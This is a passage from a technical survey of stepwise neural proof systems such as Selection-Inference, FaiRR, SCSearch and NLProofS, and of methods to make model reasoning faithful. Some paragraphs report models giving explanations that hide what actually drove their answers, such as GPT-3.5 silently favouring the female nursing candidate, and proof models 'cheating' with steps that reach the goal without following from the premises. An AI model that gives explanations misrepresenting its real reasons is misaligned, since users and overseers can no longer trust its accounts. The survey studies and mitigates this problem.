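The validity complaint is about what these models learn to do. Hong and colleagues point out that EntailmentWriter's training maximizes the likelihood of the reference trees. If *x* is the input and *y*₁ to *y*ₗ are the tokens of the reference tree, training tries to raise

log *p*(*y*₁ | *x*) + log *p*(*y*₂ | *y*₁, *x*) + … + log *p*(*y*ₗ | *y*₁ … *y*ₗ₋₁, *x*).

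Each term is the log of the probability that the model assigns to the next correct token, given the input and the correct tokens so far. No term measures whether a conclusion follows from its premises. Suppose the reference tree for Anne begins "sent1 & sent2". A model that assigns more probability to "sent1 & sent5" scores lower because this differs from the reference. It would also score lower for favoring "sent2 & sent1", although the order of the premises makes no difference to the logic.

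The training objective rewards validity indirectly, through imitation. A model that learned the reference trees perfectly would write valid steps because the annotators did. Bostrom and colleagues argue that this objective encourages a model to reach the goal without constraining it to get there soundly. Every tree in EntailmentWriter's training set ends at the goal, written "-> hypot", so the model learns to end every proof that way and may do so before it has gathered enough premises.

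Dalvi and colleagues examined 50 imperfect trees and found errors that fit this description. About half had wrong or missing facts. One tree meant to explain why mosquitoes move towards carbon dioxide left out the necessary fact that mosquitoes eat animal blood. In another tree, about compression waves, the model wrote the goal in place of an intermediate conclusion and then concluded it again in the last step. Under 5% of the trees stated the goal early in this literal way.

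About a fifth had the right facts but combined them incorrectly. When asked whether a person can see someone in a dark room, the model combined "a person is in a dark room" with "a person is looking into the dark room" and concluded that the person outside can see the person inside. This contradicts the answer it was supposed to explain, so the influence of the target answer can't account for every invalid step.

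Imitation also encourages repetition. Dalvi and colleagues found that 41% of the failed steps in their sample just repeated a premise. They suspect this happens because the conclusions in the training trees share so many words with the premises. Such a step is logically valid, but it doesn't advance the proof.

Creswell and Shanahan give more blatant examples from their extended EntailmentWriter, which they trained on ProofWriter puzzles. When asked whether the cat sees the cat, the model cited a rule whose conclusion is that the cat is nice, and concluded from it that the cat sees the cat. They say the model often "cheats" like this, ending with a step that answers the question but does not follow. They don't report how often, and the model did poorly on these puzzles in general, answering little more than half of the true-or-false questions correctly.

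The all-at-once ProofWriter is the best counterexample. It also learned by imitating whole proofs, with the question in its input and nothing to enforce valid steps. It still produced correct proofs for 98% of test questions that were no deeper than those it was trained on. But it had about 70,000 training questions in simple, uniform language, whereas EntailmentWriter had 1,313 trees about school science. Imitation can therefore produce valid proofs when there are many examples and the test resembles them, but it doesn't guarantee that any particular proof is valid. When ProofWriter was trained only on puzzles up to depth 3, most of its depth-5 proofs were wrong.

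### Does low confidence reveal a bad proof?

A model that sometimes writes invalid steps might still give them low probabilities, which would warn a user. Bostrom and colleagues tested this with a 3-billion-parameter T5 trained the same way as EntailmentWriter. They paired each set of premises with its original goal and with a false one taken from another question with similar wording, and checked by hand that the premises did not prove the false goals. The model wrote a tree for every goal. To measure its confidence, they computed the sum above for the model's own tree and divided it by the number of tokens, which gives the average log probability per token.

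They reported the result as an AUROC, or "area under the receiver operating characteristic". If a user accepts every tree whose confidence is above some threshold, lowering the threshold lets in more of the provable goals but also more of the unprovable ones. The curve plots the share of provable goals accepted against the share of unprovable goals accepted for every possible threshold, and the AUROC is the area beneath it. This area equals the probability that a randomly chosen provable goal has higher confidence than a randomly chosen unprovable one. Perfect separation scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5.

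The model scored 0.57 with only the necessary premises and 0.62 with distractors added. It was almost as confident in its proofs of goals that did not follow from the premises as in its proofs of goals that did. Bostrom and colleagues conclude that the model's probabilities do not penalize invalid steps.

That conclusion goes a little further than the test supports. The average covers every token in the tree, including labels, punctuation and copied phrases, so it could hide a sharp drop at one bad step. A more direct test would compare the probabilities of a valid and an invalid conclusion from the same premises. The model's training also included no unprovable goals, so it had no example of any response other than a finished proof. ProofWriter's training did include unprovable questions, for which the correct proof is "None", and the all-at-once model handled 99.4% of them correctly.

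Bostrom and colleagues also trained a second version, with mismatched goals in half of its training examples. It began its output with "T" if the goal was provable and "F" if not, and the probability it gave to "T" separated the two kinds of goal almost perfectly, with AUROCs of 0.97 and 0.95. The first version's poor scores therefore reflect how it was trained and how the researchers measured its confidence, not a general limit of T5 or of language models. But the second version writes its answer before the proof, as the all-at-once ProofWriter does, so it can correctly write "T" and follow it with a proof that makes no sense.

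## How can each conclusion be made to depend only on the premises shown for it?

The iterative ProofWriter has every premise in its input when it draws a conclusion, so readers can't tell from its citations which ones it used. One remedy is to restrict the input. If the model that writes a conclusion receives only two sentences, the conclusion can't depend on any other premise, and a record of the model's input is an accurate list of citations.

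In *Selection-Inference*, Creswell, Shanahan and Higgins (2022) built a system on this principle at DeepMind. One module picks premises and another draws conclusions from them. The idea of specialized modules came from earlier work such as neural module networks, which often relied on hand-crafted parts, but *Selection-Inference* uses a general language model for both modules.

### Two calls for every step

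Each step takes two calls to the language model. The selection module receives the question and the context, which is the list of all the premises, and picks the few that it will combine. The inference module receives only those sentences and writes one conclusion. A program adds this conclusion to the context, where later steps can use it, and the cycle starts again. If *q* is the question and *C*ₖ is the context at step *k*, then:

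- *s*ₖ = Selection(*q*, *C*ₖ)
- *i*ₖ = Inference(*s*ₖ)
- *C*ₖ₊₁ = *C*ₖ ∪ {*i*ₖ}

The restriction is in the second line, which contains neither the question nor the context. When "Steve is blue" was added to its input, ProofWriter changed its conclusion from Chris to Dave but cited the same two sentences. In Selection-Inference, an extra sentence can affect the conclusion only by changing which premises the selection module picks, because the inference module receives only those premises.

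Withholding the question also matters, because it keeps the module from favoring the goal as its conclusion. If the module were given the goal "Anne is happy", it could write that sentence whatever its premises were, much as EntailmentWriter can end any proof by writing the label for the goal.

In the first version, neither module had any special training. Both used a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Gopher family, and each prompt began with worked examples. The selection examples paired a context and a question with the right premises, while the inference examples paired premises with a conclusion and left out the question.

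### Pointing to premises instead of writing them

The simplest selection module would write out the premises it selected. But it could then write "Nice people are happy" even if the context didn't contain that sentence, and the inference module would draw a valid conclusion from an invented premise. Creswell and colleagues found that this often happened.

So the selection module picks sentences from the context instead of writing its own. The language model scores each sentence in the context by how likely it is to come next in the prompt, and a program takes the one with the highest score. The score is the sum of the log probabilities of the sentence's tokens, given a prompt that includes the context, the question and any sentences already picked. The program adds the chosen sentence to the prompt and repeats this for the next premise. For the ProofWriter puzzles, the word "Therefore" is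 also a candidate, and picking it ends the selection.

Scoring every sentence for every pick is slow, so Creswell and Shanahan fine-tuned a second version of the selection module to write sentence labels, such as "sent 2. We know that sent 1." A program looks up the labels and passes the corresponding sentences to the inference module. The selection module's training examples also include the conclusion, so the module, which is given the question, learns to write a conclusion of its own. This does no harm, because the program extracts only the labels, and the inference module therefore receives only the selected sentences, whatever else the selection module writes.

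### What the design guarantees

Creswell and Shanahan built their later system to match their definitions of a step, a trace, a connected trace and a valid trace. A connected trace uses only the given premises and earlier conclusions. In a valid trace, every inference also follows from its selection. The system satisfies the first three definitions by construction. Each pair of calls produces a step, and the program's record of these steps is the trace. The trace is connected because the selection module can only point to items on a list of the given premises and earlier conclusions. The researchers still found made-up facts in 1% of the problems on EntailmentBank's easiest task. They suspect that the selection module sometimes produced wrongly formatted output, which a program could detect and reject.

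An inference may not follow from the premises selected for it. One ProofWriter puzzle contained the rule "If someone is red and kind then they are smart." The selection module picked this rule and then picked "Gary is kind" twice, and the inference module concluded that Gary is smart. The trace is connected because every selected sentence came from the context, but the step is invalid because neither sentence establishes that Gary is red. The answer was still correct, because a longer proof from the full set of premises proves it.

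The earlier system made a similar mistake about Erin. It selected the rule that if Erin is smart and rough, she is white, along with the facts that she is green and rough, and concluded that she is white. The conclusion was also true, because another rule in the puzzle made all rough things white.

The inference module never received the question, so an attempt to reach the right answer can't explain its output in either case. A likelier explanation is that it was trained on steps from correct proofs, which included no selections from which nothing follows. Given a rule and facts that nearly fit, it draws a conclusion as if they did fit. When Creswell and Shanahan gave it correct selections from ProofWriter, its conclusions were right at least 99.9% of the time.

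Validity therefore depends heavily on the selection module, which has the harder task. Creswell and colleagues trained the inference module to over 99% accuracy on ProofWriter with only 300 updates. After 40,000 updates, the selection module matched the reference selection more than 80% of the time at most proof depths. It was especially error-prone on the first steps of long proofs, where the right choice depends on the steps that follow.

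The restriction makes a bad step easier to catch. A reader can see that Gary's step is wrong by checking it against the rule and the repeated fact, without searching the puzzle's other fourteen sentences for what the model might have used. But the restriction does not remove what the network learned in training, so an inference module can still add background knowledge that appears in neither premise.

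### Deciding when to stop

The first version of Selection-Inference ran for a fixed number of steps, such as two for a two-step puzzle, and treated the last conclusion as its result. This works in an experiment, where the researchers know how long each proof is, but someone with a new question doesn't know how many steps it needs.

Creswell and Shanahan added a third language model, the halter, which runs after every step. For multiple-choice questions, it first receives the question and the latest conclusion and determines whether it can answer. If it can, it then receives the conclusion and the answer choices, without the question, and picks the choice closest to the conclusion.

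One example question is what would most effectively reduce air traffic congestion at a busy airport. After two steps, the system has concluded that congestion usually decreases as the number of runways increases. The halter matches this to the choice "increasing the number of runways at the airport". A model given the question at this stage might choose the same answer from general knowledge and ignore the reasoning. Without the question, the choices alone don't show that the goal is to reduce congestion.

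The halter for ProofWriter puzzles receives the question and the conclusion together and answers "True", "False" or "Unknown" in one stage. The researchers considered this safe because the dataset contains a negated version of every statement, with the opposite answer. A halter that answered from the question alone would score 50%.

If the halter returns "Unknown", the system takes another step. If it reaches a preset maximum number of steps, it stops and "Unknown" becomes its final answer. In the original ProofWriter puzzles, "Unknown" is the correct answer when the premises neither prove nor disprove a statement. Creswell and Shanahan removed the puzzles with that answer, so in their results "Unknown" always means that the system failed to find an answer that exists. The response is still useful as a warning, because accuracy on ProofWriter was nearly perfect when they left out the questions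 that received it.

The halter also introduces errors. Even when given correct proofs, it answered only 88.8% of EntailmentBank's science questions correctly, compared with almost all of the ProofWriter questions.

The researchers trained each part separately. A step from a reference proof provides one training example each for the selection module, the inference module and the halter. They also trained a fourth model, a value function, to guide a beam search that compares several traces. They never trained the pipeline as a whole to get more final answers right.

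Training the modules separately supports the restriction. Training for correct answers would have rewarded the step about Gary, because it led to the right answer. Over many such examples, the selection module could learn to pick sentences that prompt a useful conclusion without supporting it. Separate training avoids this incentive but requires proofs with every step written out, which are expensive to collect outside artificial puzzles. The first version of Selection-Inference avoided most of that expense by using a handful of examples in a prompt.

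### Anne's proof, call by call

Suppose the fine-tuned system has to decide whether Anne is happy. The context contains the same five sentences as before:

1. Anne is kind.
2. Kind people are nice.
3. Nice people are happy.
4. Anne is young.
5. Young people are loud.

If everything goes well, the system makes six calls.

| Call | Module | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Selection | The question and sentences 1 to 5 | "sent 2. We know that sent 1." |
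| 2 | Inference | "Kind people are nice. We know that Anne is kind." | "Anne is nice" |
| 3 | Halter | The question and "Anne is nice" | "Unknown" |
| 4 | Selection | The question, sentences 1 to 5 and "Anne is nice" as sentence 6 | "sent 3. We know that sent 6." |
| 5 | Inference | "Nice people are happy. We know that Anne is nice." | "Anne is happy" |
| 6 | Halter | The question and "Anne is happy" | "True" |

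The second and fifth calls are the two steps of the proof. Neither has the distractors or the question in its input. In the fifth call, the inference module also doesn't receive the fact that Anne is kind, because only the first step needed it.

Suppose the selection module picks sentences 1 and 5 in the first call. An end-to-end model that cited these two sentences could still conclude "Anne is happy", because it would also have sentences 2 and 3 in its input. The inference module receives only "Young people are loud. We know that Anne is kind." It may wrongly conclude that Anne is loud, as it did with Gary and Erin, but nothing in its input suggests that Anne is happy, so the mistake no longer looks like a proof of the goal.

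### Splitting selection in two

Sanyal and colleagues divide the work further in FaiRR, which they designed for puzzles made up of facts, such as "Anne is kind", and rules, such as "Kind people are nice". It has three neural modules and a conventional program:

- The rule selector receives the goal, all the facts and all the rules, and picks one rule.
- The fact selector receives the goal, the chosen rule and all the facts, and picks one or more facts that fit the rule.
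- The knowledge composer receives only the chosen rule and facts, and writes a conclusion, which joins the list of facts.
- The solver searches the finished list for the goal or its negation. It answers "Unknown" if it finds neither.

The two selectors are versions of RoBERTa, the encoder that Clark and colleagues used to label statements as true or false. A marker precedes each sentence in the input, and the selectors classify these markers instead of generating text, so they can't output a premise that isn't in the input or misspell a label. The composer is a T5 model because its task requires generating text.

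Sanyal and colleagues made their training data from ProofWriter's. If *R* is the set of rules and *F* the set of facts, a ProofWriter example has {*R*, *F*} as its input and {*c*, *r*, *f*} as its output, where *c* is a conclusion and *r* and *f* are the rule and fact behind it. They split each example into three. The first step of Anne's proof would become:

| Model | Input | Correct output |
|---|---|---|
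| ProofWriter | Sentences 1 to 5 | "Anne is nice", with sentences 2 and 1 as its premises |
| Rule selector | The goal and sentences 1 to 5 | Sentence 2 |
| Fact selector | The goal, sentence 2 and the facts (sentences 1 and 4) | Sentence 1 |
| Knowledge composer | Sentences 2 and 1 | "Anne is nice" |

Because of this split, FaiRR must select the premises before it can write a conclusion, which reverses ProofWriter's order. Its selectors also receive the goal, unlike the iterative ProofWriter, so they can learn to avoid valid but useless steps such as concluding "Anne is loud".

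FaiRR has no separate halter. Before each step, its rule selector can pick a stop marker instead of a rule. It often stops too early, which accounted for 80% of the 50 FaiRR errors that the researchers reviewed. The other 20% were wrong conclusions. None of the errors involved the garbled or invented output that made up about a fifth of ProofWriter's errors.

The division into rules and facts also limits what FaiRR can prove. For example, "Kind people are nice" and "Nice people are happy" together imply that kind people are happy, but FaiRR can't draw this conclusion because it picks only one rule at a time. Selection-Inference treats all sentences alike, so it can also work with science facts, for example that a fly is a kind of insect and that an insect has six legs.

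### Correcting a step and running the rest again

Because each step depends only on the premises shown for it, a person can repair a trace without starting over. Suppose the inference module receives the right sentences in the second call but concludes "Anne is not nice". The system adds this as sentence 6 and then tries to reach an answer from it. It will probably run out of steps and return "Unknown".

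A person checking the trace compares each conclusion with the premises above it. "Kind people are nice" and "Anne is kind" do not imply "Anne is not nice", so the fault is in the second call. The person replaces sentence 6 with "Anne is nice" and restarts the program at the third call. The first selection was correct and can stay. The fourth call now has the right sentence in its input, and the rest of the proof can proceed as in the table.

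In a longer trace, the mistake may have affected many later steps. *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs* (Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues, 2025) calls a step an "accumulation error" if it is valid in itself but relies on an earlier conclusion that is wrong. A program can find these steps by following the links from each conclusion back to its premises. In Selection-Inference, a conclusion that doesn't lead back to the false sentence can be kept. But the selection module had the false sentence in its input for every later selection, so the sentence may have influenced which premises the module chose even when it wasn't chosen itself. It is therefore safest to rerun every selection after the mistake.

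Creswell and colleagues suggest this kind of repair, but they did not test how reliably people find the bad step or how often the corrected run succeeds. They showed that the system can recover on its own from a useless step. When asked about the color of a lion, it first concluded that swans are often gray, then found the premises about lions in the next step. A false conclusion is more dangerous because it stays in the context, so they recommend that future versions check conclusions before adding them.

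People can also edit the reasoning of a model that writes a single chain of thought. With *Vis-CoT* (2025), a user flags or replaces a step in a diagram of the model's reasoning. A program then builds a new prompt from the steps up to that point, leaving out any flagged steps, and the model continues from there. *Deep Interaction* (2026) offers a similar method and notes that current models have no built-in way to pause for confirmation after each step. In both cases, the model continues from a whole passage of text, so nothing ensures that its next conclusion depends on the corrected step.

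Mukherjee and colleagues apply the restriction to checking instead. Given a finished solution to a math problem, a language model identifies the premises of each step and checks whether the step is consistent with those premises alone. This made error detection more accurate by 6 to 16 percentage points. But because the model identifies the premises after the solution is written, they show what would justify a step, which may differ from what the original model used. In Selection-Inference, the premises shown for a step and the premises used can't differ, at least among the given premises.

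A developer can repair not only a trace but also a module. FaiRR answered 96.8% of the questions correctly on puzzles with unfamiliar names. Sanyal and colleagues then retrained its modules one at a time on such puzzles. Retraining the composer raised accuracy to 98.5%, retraining the rule selector raised it to 97.3%, and retraining the fact selector made almost no difference.

These figures are hard to reconcile with their finding that most errors were early stops, which they attribute to the rule selector. If the rule selector were the only cause, retraining the composer could not have removed half of the errors. The sample of errors also included puzzles with familiar names, which may explain part of the mismatch. The composer may also have caused some of the early stops, because if it writes the wrong name in a conclusion, the rule selector may find no rule that applies and stop. Separate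 modules make it easier to see where a mistake surfaced, but its cause may be in an earlier step.

### The same restriction in larger models

Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) later applied the idea to a general-purpose chat model from Anthropic in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*. The model split a question into subquestions, answered each in a separate context without the original question, and then used those answers to reach a final answer. The researchers compared this method with ordinary chain of thought and with a version in which the model wrote the same kind of subquestions and answers in one continuous text.

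This second comparison separates the effect of the format from the effect of the restriction. The table shows each method's accuracy, how often its final answer changed after the researchers inserted mistakes into the reasoning, and how much its accuracy fell when the prompt contained a misleading cue, such as a user suggesting an answer.

| Method | Accuracy (%) | Answers changed by inserted mistakes (%) | Fall in accuracy with a misleading cue (points) |
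|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 86.0 | 9.6 | 11.3 |
| Subquestions in one context | 85.6 | 28.7 | 16.0 |
| Subquestions in separate contexts | 81.8 | 33.6 | 3.6 |

Writing subquestions alone made the answer depend much more on the reasoning, but only the separate contexts protected the model from the cue, and they lowered accuracy by about four points. The protection is incomplete because the whole question is in the model's context when it writes the subquestions and again when it gives the final answer.

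*A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (Luo, Nahian and colleagues, 2026) works in the opposite direction. The model first answers and explains its answer using the full input. A second model then identifies and removes everything in the input that the explanation did not cite, and the first model answers again from what is left. If the explanation cited only Anne's kindness and the loudness of young people, the model would have to answer whether Anne is happy from those two sentences.

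They illustrate the need for this with two candidates for a nursing job. GPT-3.5 chose the woman, and when the researchers swapped the candidates' genders, it chose the other candidate, who was now the woman. Its explanations never mentioned gender. Removing gender from the question and asking again ensures that the new answer can't depend on it. This changes the answer to fit the explanation, which is reasonable if the hidden influence was improper, but it could also remove a relevant fact that the explanation left out.

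The method depends on the model giving consistent explanations. On a set of questions about social stereotypes, it cut the number of hidden influences on one model from 12 to 6. It produced no such reduction for a smaller model whose explanations named different factors each time, because the second explanation could leave out something the first had included.

Researchers can also restrict the link between question and answer within a single model. In *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling*, Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues (2024) trained a model to answer from its chain of thought alone, with the question removed. Its accuracy on a set of school math problems rose from 19.6% to 57.1%, and across several tasks it came within about 3 to 4 points of a version that still had access to the question. One method in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, by Jia, Benton and Easley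 (2026), is milder. It blocks the answer's attention to the prompt only while the training program computes updates to the model's weights. The finished model has full access to the prompt, so the method encourages it to rely on its written reasoning but does not force it to.

Both methods limit what the final answer can draw on, whereas Selection-Inference limits what each conclusion can draw on. While the model writes its chain of thought, every sentence can still depend on the whole question and everything written so far. A model trained this way could write that Anne is happy because of sentences 1 and 5, and then answer "true" based on that conclusion, even if the conclusion also depended on premises that the reasoning never cited.

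## How does a separate search controller choose the next step?

Restricting what the inference module receives makes each step easier to check, but something still has to choose which sentences to combine to find the proof. The number of options grows quickly, because *n* sentences form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. Anne's five sentences form 10 pairs, and the 25 sentences in EntailmentBank's second task form 300. Each new conclusion can also be paired with every sentence already on the list, so after 20 conclusions, a list that began with 25 sentences has 45, which form 990 pairs.

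The number of possible proofs grows even faster. With 25 premises there are 300 choices for the first step, 325 for the second and 351 for the third, so there are about 34 million possible three-step sequences. Trying them all is impractical when each step takes a call to a language model.

A search controller decides which steps to try, which results to keep and when to give up. It can be an ordinary program, a trained network or a combination. The first version of Selection-Inference had almost no controller, since it made one selection after another and never went back to try a different one.

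### A queue of sentence pairs

Bostrom and colleagues built a system called SCSearch, which has three neural parts. A step model writes a conclusion from two sentences. A heuristic gives each pair of sentences a score that estimates how promising it is. An entailment model judges whether a conclusion establishes the goal. An ordinary program connects them:

1. Put every pair of premises in a queue, ordered by heuristic score.
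2. Remove the pair with the highest score.
3. Give the step model those two sentences and sample one conclusion.
4. If the search has already produced this conclusion, go back to 2.
5. Otherwise, record the step. If the conclusion entails the goal, stop.
6. If it doesn't, pair the conclusion with every premise and every earlier conclusion, add these pairs to the queue and go back to 2.

The search fails if the queue is empty or if it reaches 20 steps, a little more than the 17 steps in EntailmentBank's longest tree. Because all the pairs are ranked in one queue, the program can leave one line of reasoning for another and return to it later. But it tries each pair only once, so a poor conclusion from the right pair can keep it from finding the proof.

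The step model never receives the goal, so the goal can affect only the order in which the program tries pairs of premises. Selection-Inference also withholds the goal from its inference module. Steps with three or more premises don't fit into a queue of pairs, but Bostrom and colleagues found that they could rewrite such steps as several smaller ones.

The program stops when it reaches a conclusion that entails the goal, as judged by a network trained to tell whether one sentence follows from another. The network must give a probability of at least 0.81. With this strict threshold, about 96% of the conclusions accepted in a hand-labeled test did entail the goal, but about a third of those that entailed it were missed. For example, the network did not accept that "Sugar is soluble in water" establishes that sugar cubes will dissolve in water, though a reader who knows the word "soluble" probably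 would.

### Ranking the pairs

A good heuristic has to favor pairs that are both compatible, meaning that something worthwhile follows from them, and useful for proving the goal. "Anne is young" and "Young people are loud" are compatible but not useful. Bostrom and colleagues compared six heuristics:

- **Breadth-first** takes the pairs in the order in which they joined the queue.
- **Overlap** counts the words that the two sentences share.
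- **Overlap with goal** also takes into account the words they share with the goal.
- **Repetition** uses the step model's habit of copying a premise when two premises don't fit together. The more likely the model is to copy the first sentence, the lower the pair ranks.
- **Learned** uses a network trained to tell the premises of real steps from pairs in which a random sentence has replaced one of the premises.
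- **Learned with goal** uses a similar network that also receives the goal. The full SCSearch system uses this one.

If the goal-aware network works well on Anne's puzzle, it ranks sentences 1 and 2 first among the 10 pairs. The step model generates "Anne is nice" from them, which becomes sentence 6. This does not entail "Anne is happy", so the program adds the five pairs that include sentence 6 to the nine remaining pairs. The network ranks sentences 3 and 6 first among these 14, the step model generates "Anne is happy" from them, and the search ends after two steps. The search could also have combined sentences 2 and 3 into "Kind people are happy", which FaiRR can't do, and then applied that to Anne.

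Breadth-first search would need 13 steps if it took the pairs in numerical order, because it must try all 10 original pairs before using "Anne is nice". With 25 premises, it can't find any proof longer than one step, because the original pairs fill the first 300 places in the queue and the search ends after 20 pairs.

Counting shared words is only a rough guide. Sentences 2 and 3 share three words ("nice", "people" and "are"), so a search using the overlap heuristic combines them first and derives "Kind people are happy". But this conclusion shares three words with each of its premises and only one with "Anne is kind", so the search would combine it with one of those premises before trying "Anne is kind".

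The heuristic also has to keep incompatible sentences away from the step model. Suppose the program pairs "Anne is kind" with "Nice people are happy". The step model might wrongly generate "Anne is happy", and the entailment model would accept this because it compares only the conclusion with the goal. Bostrom and colleagues found similar mistakes. In one case, the premises were that an earthquake can change the earth's surface and that "in a short amount of time" means roughly the same as "rapidly". Their step model generated the conclusion that an earthquake changes the surface rapidly.

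### Steps in both directions

SCSearch uses only forward chaining. Hong and colleagues combined it with backward chaining, from the goal towards the premises, in their system, MetGen.

MetGen has modules for three types of reasoning, which cover more than 90% of the steps in EntailmentBank:

| Module | Pattern | Example of a forward step |
|---|---|---|
| Substitution | What is true of every *X* is true of a particular *X* | A planet's mass causes its gravity, and Earth is a planet, so Earth's mass causes its gravity |
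| Conjunction | Two statements about the same thing combine into one | Splashing chemicals can harm the eyes, and they sometimes splash during experiments, so splashing during experiments can harm the eyes |
| If-then | A rule applies to a case that meets its condition | If one thing requires another, the other is important to it. Star formation requires nuclear fusion, so fusion is important to star formation |

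Each module has a forward and a backward version. The forward version receives two premises and writes a conclusion. The backward version receives a conclusion and one premise and writes a second premise that would complete the step. Given "Anne is happy" and "Nice people are happy", it should write "Anne is nice". Reasoning from a conclusion to something that would explain it is called abduction.

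Hong and colleagues first trained the modules on Wikipedia sentences that a program had rearranged into the three patterns, then on steps from EntailmentBank. They built one version of the system with six separate T5 models and another with a single T5 that receives a label such as "deductive substitution:" before its input.

MetGen keeps track of its progress with states. A state consists of a target and the sentences available to prove it. At the start of Anne's puzzle, the target is "Anne is happy" and the available sentences are 1 to 5. A forward step replaces the premises it used with their conclusion, while a backward step replaces the target:

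| Step | New target | Available sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Forward, from sentences 1 and 2 | "Anne is happy" | "Anne is nice", 3, 4, 5 |
| Backward, from the goal and sentence 3 | "Anne is nice" | 1, 2, 4, 5 |

Either way, one more forward step completes the proof.

The controller is a single network that reads the target and all the available sentences and produces three kinds of scores. A step score rates each possible step. Anne's puzzle has 15 of these at the start, made up of 10 pairs of premises for forward steps and five combinations of the goal with a premise for backward steps. A fact score rates how closely a sentence relates to the target, and the program uses it at the beginning to throw out likely distractors. A state score rates the state as a whole. For a state *R* with *n* sentences *s*₁ to *s*ₙ, it is

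*G*(*R*) = λ × (average fact score of *s*₁ … *s*ₙ) + (1 − λ) × *c*(*R*),

where *c*(*R*) is the network's overall rating of the state, between 0 and 1, and λ is a weight that it learns in training. The first part favors states with few distractors left.

Hong and colleagues trained the controller on pairs of candidate states, one better and one worse. If their scores are *x*⁺ and *x*⁻, the penalty is max(0, *x*⁻ − *x*⁺ + 0.1), which is zero when the better state scores at least 0.1 higher. Many of the worse states came from the modules' own mistakes, so the controller was trained on the kind of error it would have to detect. When a module's conclusion differed too much from the annotators' version, the state containing it became a negative example.

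The search is a beam search, which keeps a fixed number of the best candidates and discards the rest. In each round, the program takes up to ten states and tries the top 10% of the steps available in each. It runs each forward step through all three forward modules and each backward step through all three backward modules, so the controller does not choose the type of reasoning. The program then keeps the ten new states with the highest scores.

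After at most five rounds, the program matches the target of each state to the most similar available sentence and returns the tree with the highest score. This match can go wrong because similar sentences can mean different things. From "Anne is happy" and "Anne is young", a backward module might write "Young people are happy". Nothing in the puzzle supports this sentence, which is harmless while it is only a target, but the program could match it to "Young people are loud" and return the result as a proof. The algorithm also returns a tree for every goal, which suits EntailmentBank because every goal there has a proof.

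*Natural Language Deduction with Incomplete Information* (Sprague, Bostrom and colleagues, 2022) extends SCSearch with a second queue for backward steps and adds a check on each step. After a backward step, the forward model must recover the original conclusion from the premise and the newly written sentence. After a forward step, the backward model must recover each premise from the conclusion and the other premise. This check catches invalid steps, but it doesn't catch "Young people are happy", because that sentence would prove the goal if it were true.

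### Scoring a trace as it grows

Creswell and Shanahan also use beam search, but they search over whole traces and use only forward reasoning. Their selection module can sample different selections from the same context, so a trace can branch at every step. The program starts with an empty trace and samples *P* candidate first steps. A language model called the value function scores them, and the program keeps the best *B*. It then samples *P* next steps for each of these, scores all *B* × *P* longer traces and again keeps the best *B*. This continues until the halter has stopped every trace.

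Suppose *P* is 3 and *B* is 2. The three candidates for the first step of Anne's puzzle might be "Anne is nice", "Anne is loud" and "Kind people are happy". A good value function would drop the trace about Anne being loud. The two remaining traces would then produce six candidates for the second step, and either trace could reach the goal.

The value function receives the context, the question and the trace so far. Its score is the log of the probability it gives to the word "correct". Creswell and Shanahan took their correct examples from the beginnings of reference traces. They made incorrect ones by replacing one premise of the latest step with a random sentence from the context and having the inference module draw a new conclusion. A step counts as correct only if it is valid and belongs to the shortest reference proof. "Anne is loud" would count as incorrect even though it follows from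 its premises. Combining the two requirements is convenient for the search, but a user who sees a low score can't tell whether the step is invalid or just unhelpful.

SCSearch's heuristic scores a pair of sentences before the step model writes a conclusion, whereas the value function scores the step afterwards and can therefore reject a bad conclusion drawn from a good selection. This takes more computation, because the system has to write every candidate step before it can discard any. Creswell and Shanahan also point out that their selections can contain more than two sentences, which helps with ProofWriter rules that have several conditions.

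The value function does not reliably penalize wasted steps. In one of the highest-scoring ProofWriter traces, the model derives "the rabbit needs the rabbit" from the same premises three times in a row. The value function assigned this trace more than 99.999% confidence. Creswell and Shanahan attribute such repetition to the ProofWriter proofs used in training, which often repeat steps.

### Valid but irrelevant, or relevant but invalid

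Both SCSearch and the system by Creswell and Shanahan withhold the goal from the module that writes conclusions. Yang and colleagues argue that this prevents the module from inventing steps that lead to the goal, but that the module then tends to draw conclusions that are valid but irrelevant.

In one example, EntailmentWriter, which receives the goal as input, invented a step. The goal was "The next new moon will occur on June 30." The two premises were that a new moon is a phase of the moon and that a phase occurs 28 days after its last occurrence. EntailmentWriter generated the conclusion that the next new moon will occur 28 days after June 2. Neither premise mentions June, but June 2 is 28 days before June 30, so the model seems to have produced the date to fit the goal.

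Giving the goal to the selection module alone helps, but it doesn't completely solve the relevance problem, because the same two sentences can support several conclusions. Suppose splashing chemicals can harm people and their eyes, and splashing happens during experiments. It follows that splashing during experiments can harm people, and also that it can harm the eyes. Only one of these conclusions may lead to the goal, and a module that isn't given the goal may produce the other. In RuleTaker, a rule and the facts that satisfy it usually allow just one conclusion. Yang and colleagues suggest this difference may explain why earlier stepwise methods did well on RuleTaker but not on EntailmentBank.

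Their own system, NLProofS, gives the goal to the module that writes the steps and uses a second model to check them. The prover, a T5 model, receives the goal, all the premises and the proof so far. It proposes several next steps, each with its premises and conclusion. The verifier, a RoBERTa model, receives only the premises and conclusion of one step and returns a validity score between 0 and 1. It would have scored the step about the moon without any information about June 30.

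Unlike Selection-Inference, NLProofS lets a conclusion depend on premises that the step doesn't cite. The prover can use any premise and the goal, and the verifier then scores whether the cited premises alone are enough to support the conclusion. If a high score is correct, the step is valid, but it may not show how the prover reached the conclusion.

Training the verifier required invalid steps, which the datasets don't contain, so Yang and colleagues generated them from valid ones by removing a premise or replacing it with a similar-looking distractor. For RuleTaker, they also negated conclusions. For EntailmentBank, they added steps whose conclusion repeated a premise, so the verifier also learns to reject some steps that are valid but useless.

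### A proof is as strong as its weakest step

NLProofS scores each step by averaging the verifier's score with the prover's, which is the likelihood the prover gave to the step when it wrote it. It then calculates a score for every statement in the proof. A given premise scores 1. If step *s* derives statement *u* from *v*₁ to *v*ₗ, then

score(*u*) = min(score(*s*), score(*v*₁), …, score(*v*ₗ)).

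The score of the goal is the score of the whole proof. The table compares two proofs that Anne is happy, using made-up numbers.

| Step | Prover | Verifier | Step score | Score of the conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2, so "Anne is nice" | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.93 | min(0.93, 1, 1) = 0.93 |
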